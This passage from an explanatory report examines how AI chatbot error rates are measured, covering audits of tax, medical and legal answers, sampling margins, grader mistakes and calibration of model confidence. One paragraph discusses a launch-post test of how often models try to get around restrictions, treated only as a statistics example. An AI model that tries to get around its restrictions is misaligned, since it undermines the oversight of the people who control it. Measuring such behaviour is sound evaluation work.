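| Used an outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Failed in some other way | 36.1% | 20.6% |

If Saturn put each failure in only one category, about a quarter of the responses failed for a reason other than an omission. That is a poor result, but it is far from chatbots giving wrong answers "most of the time". An omission can be as harmful as a false statement, though. For example, someone who learns the right tax rate but not the payment deadline may be fined.

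The all-pass rule works like the conversion from claims to responses. If a question has five required items and a model has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it will pass 44% of the time (0.85⁵). With 13 required items, the pass rate falls to 12%. Saturn's actual pass rate on hard questions, which combine several tax rules and exact figures, was 12%, compared with 54% on the easiest ones. Some of that drop may be due to longer lists of requirements, though the rules are presumably harder too.

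Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time, and the worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%. The audit is recent, and its repeated runs are a strength. However, Saturn decided what a complete answer had to contain, and it sells technology to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for the public's questions. Many human advisers might also fail a test that required them to meet every criterion in one message, without asking the client anything.

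Medical auditors have tended to count unsafe answers separately from problematic ones. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had doctors assess 888 chatbot responses to 222 patient questions seeking advice on primary care, including women's health and children's illnesses. The share of problematic responses ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama 3 70B, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

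The questions are the kind patients ask, so this study is closer to ordinary use than an exam for medical students. But the sample is small, and a rate of 5% amounts to about 11 unsafe responses. Stronger models have also replaced all four that the doctors assessed. The rates are for questions that seek advice, where a bad answer can lead directly to a bad decision, so the risk is lower for someone who asks what a word in a test report means.

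OpenAI's health test, HealthBench Professional, awards points for meeting criteria written for each conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, but this doesn't provide a more recent error rate, because responses lose points for leaving out useful information as well as for errors. OpenAI also has to adjust the scores for length, since longer responses have more chances to satisfy the criteria.

The best-known audit in law is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. These tools search a legal database before they answer, and some of the sellers had promised hallucination-free citations. A response counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, while GPT-4, without such a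 database, hallucinated on 43%.

Two of the tools hallucinated at almost the same rate, about 17%, but one was much more useful to a lawyer. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, either declining to answer or answering without support, which leaves fewer than 23% accurate. Lexis+ AI therefore gave almost four accurate answers for every hallucination, while Ask Practical Law AI gave little more than one.

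Some of the questions had false premises and others asked about recent changes in the law, and both kinds tend to cause errors. A lawyer who mostly asks for the leading case on a familiar point would probably have seen fewer errors in 2024, and should see fewer still with current tools. Still, the audit established that a link to a real database didn't by itself make the answers safe to file.

### Why audits and company figures differ so widely

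OpenAI put GPT-5.2's error rate in finance and tax below 1%, and nine months later Saturn failed 57% of financial answers from mostly newer models. Neither needs to be mistaken. The largest difference is in what they count. OpenAI's grader looks for false statements and has no list of things that a response ought to contain, so a reply that omits a crucial deadline can be free of errors. Most auditors treat an important omission, a missing source or a misleading emphasis as a fault. Each audit's rate falls steeply under a narrower definition:

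| | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 with search | 5.8% of responses have a major error | 0.8% of claims are false |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | 45% have a significant problem | 20% have a major problem of accuracy |
| Saturn | 57% are wrong or incomplete | 3.5% invent a rule |
| Draelos and colleagues, Claude | 21.6% are problematic | 5% are unsafe |
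| Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI | 35% are not accurate | 17% hallucinate |

Differences in the questions asked and in what counts as an error can combine to give the same chatbot very different error rates. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's claims are false in everyday conversations, and 4% are false when the questions are hard. An auditor asks only hard questions, and each response contains ten claims. If errors are independent, 34% of the responses will contain at least one false claim. Suppose also that a third of the remaining responses leave out something the auditor requires. The auditor will then fail 56% of the responses, while the company can truthfully report that 1% of the chatbot's claims in everyday conversations are false.

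Product differences widen the gap. OpenAI's launch figures come from a model with search enabled and reasoning set to maximum, while audits often include free versions. Saturn's results suggest that using a free version can by itself add 14 points to the failure rate. The news, medical and legal audits also predate GPT-5.2, so some of the faults they found will have since disappeared.

Commercial interests widen the differences between published figures. A company can choose which measure to announce, and OpenAI has moved from reporting absolute error rates on ordinary prompts towards reporting relative improvements on difficult ones. Auditors choose their questions and their pass mark, and an alarming result gets more attention than a reassuring one. Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, and it quotes the head of Microsoft AI in support of independent auditors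 with access to the companies' systems. Access would matter more than independence alone. An auditor who could draw a random sample of real conversations and grade the responses for both falsehoods and serious omissions could produce a figure that neither companies nor outside auditors can produce now. Privacy is an obstacle, but OpenAI already removes identifying details from the conversations it uses for its own tests.

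Until someone does this, which figure to use depends on the request. OpenAI's estimate of roughly one seriously wrong response in 17 is more relevant for an everyday question to a good model with search, though it may be too high for the models of late 2026. Saturn's results are more relevant for a question about how two tax rules interact, because such questions are a tiny part of OpenAI's sample and its average is a poor guide to their error rate.

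## How exact a published error rate is

OpenAI published two different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the launch post. From 2:23 to 3:11 in the afternoon, the post listed a rate of 4.2%. By 5:20, OpenAI had changed it to 2% and lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening, it had restored both original rates, which also appear in the current online version of the post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

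The revision also changed the comparison between the models. Astra's rate is 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 8.0 to 7.4.

OpenAI told Forlini that most test results have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the test run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. Noise of a few points is small compared with a score of 90%, but about as large as an error rate of 4.2%. Some of what OpenAI calls noise is also a difference between models, because each checkpoint is a different model.

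The system card's hallucination tests use conversations that users had flagged. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the 4.2% might be due to chance.

### How many questions are enough

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that testers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different rate. If the items are independent, the usual 95% margin is:

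margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the number of questions. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would include the true rate.

| Test items | Errors at a measured rate of 4.2% | 95% margin (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4 | 3.9 | 0.3% to 8.1% |
| 500 | 21 | 1.8 | 2.4% to 6.0% |
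| 1,000 | 42 | 1.2 | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 210 | 0.6 | 3.6% to 4.8% |

Testing ten times as many items makes the margin only about three times narrower. The formula is also slightly wrong when there are few errors, because the real uncertainty extends further above the measured rate than below it. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 2.8% to 6.3% for 21 errors in 500 items.

With 500 items, the drop from 4.2% to 2% would be from 21 errors to 10. Two separate samples of 500 would differ by that much about one time in 20 by chance, so chance would be an unlikely but possible explanation. With 5,000 items, the drop would be from 210 errors to 100, which chance could not plausibly explain. OpenAI presumably used the same questions each time, which makes chance a less likely explanation in either case. Both models' rates also fell together and then returned to exactly their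 earlier values, which suggests that OpenAI switched between two sets of results, perhaps from different settings.

Published scores sometimes show how large a test is. The launch post and its earlier versions give scores for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, that include 97.6%, 87.8%, 80.5% and 73.2%. A model would get these scores by solving 40, 36, 33 or 30 out of 41 problems, so one problem is probably worth 2.4 points. The four hallucination rates are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if the test had 500 items. But four rates rounded to one decimal place have a 1-in-16 chance of all being multiples of 0.2% anyway, so this is only weak evidence.

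The margin is also valid only if testers ran one test and reported the result. OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of the model's reasoning settings. For a hallucination rate, the best result is presumably the lowest. Suppose a model has five settings, all with a true error rate of 4.2%, and testers try each on a separate set of 500 questions. The lowest of the five results will average about 3.2%. The effect is smaller if the settings share questions, because a hard set raises all five rates together. But reporting the lowest rate always makes the model look better, and users who choose another setting may get a different error rate.

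### When a test finds no errors

The formula above gives a margin of zero if a model makes no errors, which can't be right. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a test of *n* independent items finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule estimates the highest error rate at which a clean result is still plausible. A model with an error rate of *p* answers *n* items without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

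Claude Fable 5 had no failures on HALC-Bench's 204 questions, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. To show that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 answers, testers would need about 30,000 answers with no serious errors.

The Astra launch post also reports a different kind of test, which measures how often a model tries to get around restrictions. Astra's rate is 0.00% and Sol's is 0.29%. Sol's figure could come from a single attempt in about 340 runs. If the test was that small, Astra's true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and a model with Sol's rate would have had a 37% chance of scoring zero. With 3,000 runs, the upper limit for Astra would be 0.1%, and the improvement would be clear.

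### Questions that go together

The margins so far are too narrow if the items are related, as Evan Miller of Anthropic explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, or repeat the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for these clusters made the margin more than three times as wide on some popular benchmarks. Testing with a ninth as many independent questions would also make the margin three times as wide.

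Claim-level error rates have the same problem, since many claims come from one response. If each response contains *m* claims, the margin grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the claims of a response are unrelated to one another, and 1 if the claims in a response are always all true or all false. Suppose a tester checks 500 claims, ten from each of 50 responses, and finds 4.2% of them false. With ρ at 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the margin is 3.4 points instead of 1.8. With ρ at 1, the tester has in effect checked only 50 items, and the margin is 5.6 points, which is larger than the error rate itself. HalluHard takes up to 15 claims from one conversation, so a reader who used its number of claims as *n* would get a range that is far too narrow.

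Comparisons between models can be more exact than their separate margins suggest. All the models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score, and part of the luck cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the margin from the difference between the models' scores on each question. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the first version of AA-Omniscience, and Fable 5 answered 65.4% correctly. If the two models had answered separate sets of 6,000 questions, the margin on the 1.8-point difference would be 1.7 points, so the improvement would be barely distinguishable from luck. If their results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range Miller found for leading models, the margin is 1.2 points and the improvement is more convincing.

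Some published differences are too small to matter. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have net scores of 46.3 and 46.1 on the current 3,000 questions, with margins of about 3.0 and 1.9 points. The 0.2-point lead is well within those margins, so it isn't a good reason to choose one model over the other. Their overall error rates are 22.1% and 2.2%, with margins of 1.5 and 0.5 points. That 19.9-point difference is much larger than the margins, so it is real.

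Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is less exact than these figures because it leaves out right answers. Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate of 57% comes from about 630 responses and has a margin of almost 4 points. At 95% accuracy, only 150 responses would remain. The rate gets less precise as models improve, unless the testers keep adding harder questions.

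### Mistakes by the grader

More questions reduce the sampling margin, but they don't correct a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the grader catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of right ones. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags as wrong | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Grader passes as right | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
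| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The published error rate would be 8.75% instead of the true 5%, and 54% of the answers that the grader flagged would be right. The grader misjudges only 5.75% of all answers, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the small share of right answers that it flags by mistake outnumbers the errors it catches.

If *s* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, *f* is the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, and *r* is the reported error rate, then:

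r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate *p* gives the correction:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The same grader overstates low error rates and understates high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are. It reports 5% for a model that makes no errors, 20% for a model with a true rate of 20%, and 35% for one with a true rate of 40%. If a developer halved a model's true error rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate would fall from 8.0% to 6.5%, a reduction of only about 19%.

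A low reported error rate limits how many false alarms there can be. If a benchmark reports 4.2%, its grader can't have marked more than about 4.2% of the correct answers as wrong, or the reported rate would be higher. But at that limit, every reported error would be a false alarm.

To use the correction, testers need good estimates of *s* and *f*, which they get by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. A small error in *f* can change the corrected rate a lot. In the example, a reported rate of 8.75% means a true rate of 7.5% if the grader really flags 3% of right answers, but 2.4% if it flags 7%. Estimating *f* to within two percentage points takes about 460 answers that people have confirmed to be right. The correction reduces bias, but dividing by *s* − *f*, here 0.75, makes the sampling margin a third wider, and the corrected rate is useful only if the tester has done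 enough checking by hand.

### How well graders agree with people

In OpenAI's August 2025 test on ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. The GPT-5 system card reports that when OpenAI looked at the disagreements, the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The grader's 75% agreement with people is hard to interpret as a measure of its accuracy without knowing which claims they checked. If 5% of the claims were false, a grader that passed every claim would agree with a perfect human assessor 95% of the time without finding any errors.

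The 75% agreement rate can't describe a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims if the grader was better than people at finding errors, as OpenAI reported. The grader marked 4.5% of that model's claims as false. Even if people had marked all of those as true, they would still have had to mark another 20.5% as false to disagree with the grader on 25% of claims. They would then have found over four times as many errors as the grader. More likely, the sample contained many more doubtful claims than an ordinary conversation does. That is a sensible way to test a grader, but it means readers can't use the 75% to correct the published 4.5%.

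Other studies have found similar levels of agreement. The 2024 paper that introduced LongFact compared SAFE, its automatic grader, with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and concluded that SAFE was right in 76. On those figures, SAFE was wrong about roughly 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any that both it and the annotators got wrong. The study is good evidence that an automatic grader can be more accurate than hurried human ones, but a grader with that error rate can't reliably measure an error rate of 1% or 2%.

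*FaithBench* (Bao et al., 2024) tested graders on human-labeled summaries chosen because programs for detecting hallucinations had disagreed about them. Even the best programs were only about 50% accurate. These cases were difficult by design, so accuracy may be higher on ordinary summaries, and newer graders should do better. Still, the result suggests that graders may miss a larger share of errors as models improve, since the obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first. A developer who measured *s* on an old model's errors might then overestimate how many of a new model's errors the grader catches.

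Short questions with a reference answer are much easier to grade, but if the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This matters most for models that make few errors. Argon's 2.2% error rate on AA-Omniscience is 66 answers marked wrong out of 3,000. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, and Argon answered half of those 30 questions correctly, 15 of its 66 recorded errors would be correct answers.

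### The same model with a new grader or new questions

Artificial Analysis has used three graders for AA-Omniscience since it launched the benchmark in November 2025. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it replaced the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview after Google deprecated the older model. A tester who grades with another company's model may therefore have to replace it even if it works well, and once that model is gone, nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly.

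The second change came on 6 August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) began using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade AA-Omniscience and two other tests because the model agreed strongly with human judgement. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributes to more robust grading. The old graders had therefore probably marked some right answers as wrong.

Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and 63 after the update, though the model itself had not changed. Not all of these changes were due to the graders, because Artificial Analysis also switched to a new version of a banking test on the same day.

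The hallucination rate could change a lot with little effect on the index, because it made up only 4% of the index at the time. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate at launch as 50%. A model would have that rate if, out of 1,000 questions, it got 600 right and 200 wrong and abstained or was partly right on the other 200. Suppose a new grader is stricter about hedged answers and marks 40 of those 200 as wrong. The hallucination rate rises to 240/400, or 60%, but the index falls by only 0.4 points. The company's assurance that the effect was small therefore helps someone who compares models by the index, but it doesn't show that hallucination rates from before and after August are comparable.

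Artificial Analysis applied the new grading to all the models on its site, so comparisons within the current leaderboard are fair. The old figures still appear in news articles and company announcements, and readers who compare them with current ones can easily mistake the effect of the new grader for a change in the model.

In October, Artificial Analysis kept the grader but moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, on which most models score lower. Version 1.1 has half as many questions, so the sampling margin is also about 40% wider.

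Fable 5.1's net score rose from about 43 on the old questions to 46 on the new ones, so the new questions didn't lower every score. The rise is small enough to be luck in the choice of questions, but it means readers can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed number of points. Comparing Fable 5.1's score on the old questions with Fable 5.2's 67 on the new ones would give a gain of about 24 points, but the gain was about 21 when both models answered the new questions.

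## Calibration experiments: whether a model's confidence tracks its errors

A confidence figure for each answer would be more useful than an average error rate, but only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. In recent experiments, models' confidence has ranged from very informative to useless. On trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its right answers a higher confidence than its wrong ones. Apple's on-device model reported about 99% confidence in nearly every answer to a set of factual questions, and most of its answers were wrong.

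### Three ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because many strings can express the same answer, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. For example, the probability of one answer may be split among "Wout Weghorst", "Weghorst" and "It was Weghorst". A method called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and taking the probability of "(A)" as the confidence. Both methods require token probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their commercial models.

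Testers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot. The percentage is generated as text, like the rest of the response, and needn't match anything the model has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for both stated confidence and the likelihood of a correct answer in models' internal activity, where a concept often corresponds to a direction in a space of many dimensions. One direction held well-calibrated information about whether the answer was right, and stated confidence lay along another, almost at right angles to the first. Steering the stated figure towards the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error, so these models had better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflected.

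The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which strongly suggests it was guessing. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but generating five extra answers takes about five times as much compute as generating one. It also measures only consistency, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

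### Two assistants with the same error rate

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. Assistant A states 80% confidence every time. Assistant B states 95% confidence on 80 answers and gets 4 of them wrong, and states 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 16 of them wrong.

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. B's are right 95% of the time at 95% confidence (76 of 80) and 20% of the time at 20% confidence (4 of 20). A reliability diagram plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A has one point there and B has two, while points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

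But only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. B's user can accept the 80 answers marked 95%, which have an error rate of 5%, and check the other 20, which contain 16 of the 20 errors. A's user has no reason to check one answer before another. Checking 20 at random would find about four errors and leave about 16 among the 80 accepted answers, an error rate of about 20%. B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination, which A's confidence lacks. At a threshold of 90%, B's coverage is 80% and A's is zero.

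Researchers use three measures to describe such differences. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. A and B both have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can achieve this by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. OpenAI gives a more extreme example, in which a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0% also has an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that a model makes few errors.

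The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a model states confidence *c* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. However, the second term shrinks as *p* approaches 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.0475, better than B's 0.07, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score therefore mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence figures.

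AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × ties)/all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of B's 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong answers gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,216 of them and ties in 368. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,216 + 184)/1,600 = 0.875.

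The table adds an Assistant C, which states 99% for its 80 right answers and 98% for its 20 wrong ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0 | 18.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Answers accepted at the best threshold | all 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Error rate among those accepted | 20% | 5% | 0% |

C has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score of the three, yet it is the most useful to someone who knows that its answers are wrong when it reports 98% confidence. Anyone else would think those answers were 98% likely to be right. Calibration matters when people read the number as a probability, and discrimination matters when they or a program use it to choose which answers to accept.

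### What early models could do

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that a 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when shown possible answers and asked whether each was true. Versions trained further on human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature of 2.5 divides the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, for example, 99% becomes 86%. The further training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

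OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a similar loss of calibration in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, and post-training weakened that match. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration and that later stages needn't preserve it. Hu and colleagues add that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, which developers use to train reasoning, also makes calibration worse.

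### Small models that are nearly always sure

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the general-purpose model that Apple lets developers use in their apps. It has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. On factual questions from two public benchmarks, its average stated confidence was 98.8% and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

Apple's model had an ECE of 70 points, the worst of the four small models in the audit. Because it always gave a confidence of about 99%, its accuracy must have been about 29%, and the ECE is the difference between the two. A developer could remove nearly all of the calibration error by replacing every confidence figure with 29%, but the confidence would still not separate right answers from wrong ones. The other three models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had the same problem, with AUROCs between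 0.47 and 0.52.

The errors were also hard to detect from the wording. Pandey and colleagues trained a program to distinguish confident right answers by Apple's system from confident wrong ones, using 15 features a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging. It reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Agreement among five repeated answers was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. When the researchers had the system abstain if its answers disagreed, accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it used more computation and answered fewer questions.

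Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, their five main models got 16% to 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Token probabilities were also too high in general, but much less so:

| | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
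|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |

On easier tests, stated confidence and the probabilities the model assigned to its answer options performed about equally well, and stated confidence was sometimes better. The gap between them is widest when a model spreads its probability over several options but still states high confidence.

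The audit used five versions of each prompt, which exposed problems that a single version would have hidden. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of its answers on one test, although it usually gave one with other wordings. Changing how the researchers scaled the token probabilities also moved the ECE by an average of 15 points, even though the models stayed the same. An ECE is therefore hard to compare with others unless it comes with a description of the prompt and the calculation.

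### Larger models do well on trivia

Confidence tracks errors much better in larger models on familiar questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together, judged its own answer in a separate request, and then answered three more times. The researchers dropped one question with a disputed answer.

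| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Later judgement of the same answer | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did about as well for this model as for Apple's. Stated confidence, which was useless for Apple's model, did better than agreement here. So no method is best for all models, and a developer has to test the alternatives on each one.

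Checking whether repeated answers agreed did not catch errors that a model made consistently. DeepSeek repeated its original mistake in all three extra answers for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. A user who accepted every unanimous answer would have accepted those six wrong answers.

The AUROCs are rough because there are so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers appears in a ninth of the pairs, so replacing a doubtful mistake with a confident one could lower the score by up to 0.11. Grading mistakes also affect the scores. An automatic check marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong, but four of those were right, and a fifth was the disputed one. When the reference answer is faulty, a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong and looks like overconfidence.

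Meyer and colleagues then asked again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent wordings. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. At a threshold of 80%, 4% to 9% of the answers switched between accepted and rejected. A single stated percentage is therefore less precise than it looks, even when the ranking is good.

### Harder tasks

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models 41 questions of the kind a financial analyst might answer by combining several documents. Each model answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a full folder. The table, calculated from his results for the two models he describes in most detail, shows what would have happened to a user who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Answers without a confidence figure count as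 not accepted.

| | Coverage at 90% confidence | Error rate among accepted answers | Error rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 79% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 66% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 96% | 19% | 21% |

When given only the relevant documents, Fable 5 behaved almost exactly like Assistant B. GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to an overconfident version of Assistant A. It gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or higher, with an average of 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Selective answering at this threshold would have roughly halved Fable 5's error rate and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's.

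The size of these gaps is uncertain. The 123 answers come from three attempts at the same 41 questions, so they aren't independent tests. Sánchez also found that his grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers given with the full folder had a confidence of 80% or more, but this share fell to about 50% after provisional corrections to the grading. Grading errors probably also account for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent overconfidence.

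Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used a far harder test, unsolved mathematics, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%.

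These estimates were very poor as probabilities, with an ECE of 51 points and a Brier score of 0.351. Estimating 10% every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.09. But the estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with estimates of 75% or more (24%), against five of the other 70 (7%). As with Assistant C, a mathematician with time to pursue 17 of the problems would have done well to follow the ranking and ignore the probabilities themselves. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and they weren't independent because some of the solved problems shared a method. The estimates were also made before an attempt, so they differ from confidence in a finished answer.

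Confidence can fail entirely to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a task calls for a judgement that models are bad at. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify the young author's answer. The correlation between confidence and correctness was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), absent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), which was on average more confident when it was wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% depending on the model, so a high figure on this task was mainly evidence of which model had given it.

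ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about moving objects, precise arithmetic, words at exact places in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

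The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has the same Brier score to three decimal places as a slightly less accurate model, so the researchers' conclusion that it isn't the best calibrated is too strong. Because the Brier score rewards accuracy, the less accurate model must have slightly better confidence figures to get the same score. The more useful result is that Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so large models don't all err in the same direction. Calibration may also be improving between generations on narrower tasks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, the stated confidence of newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models matches their accuracy better than that of the previous generation.

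### Claude Opus 5

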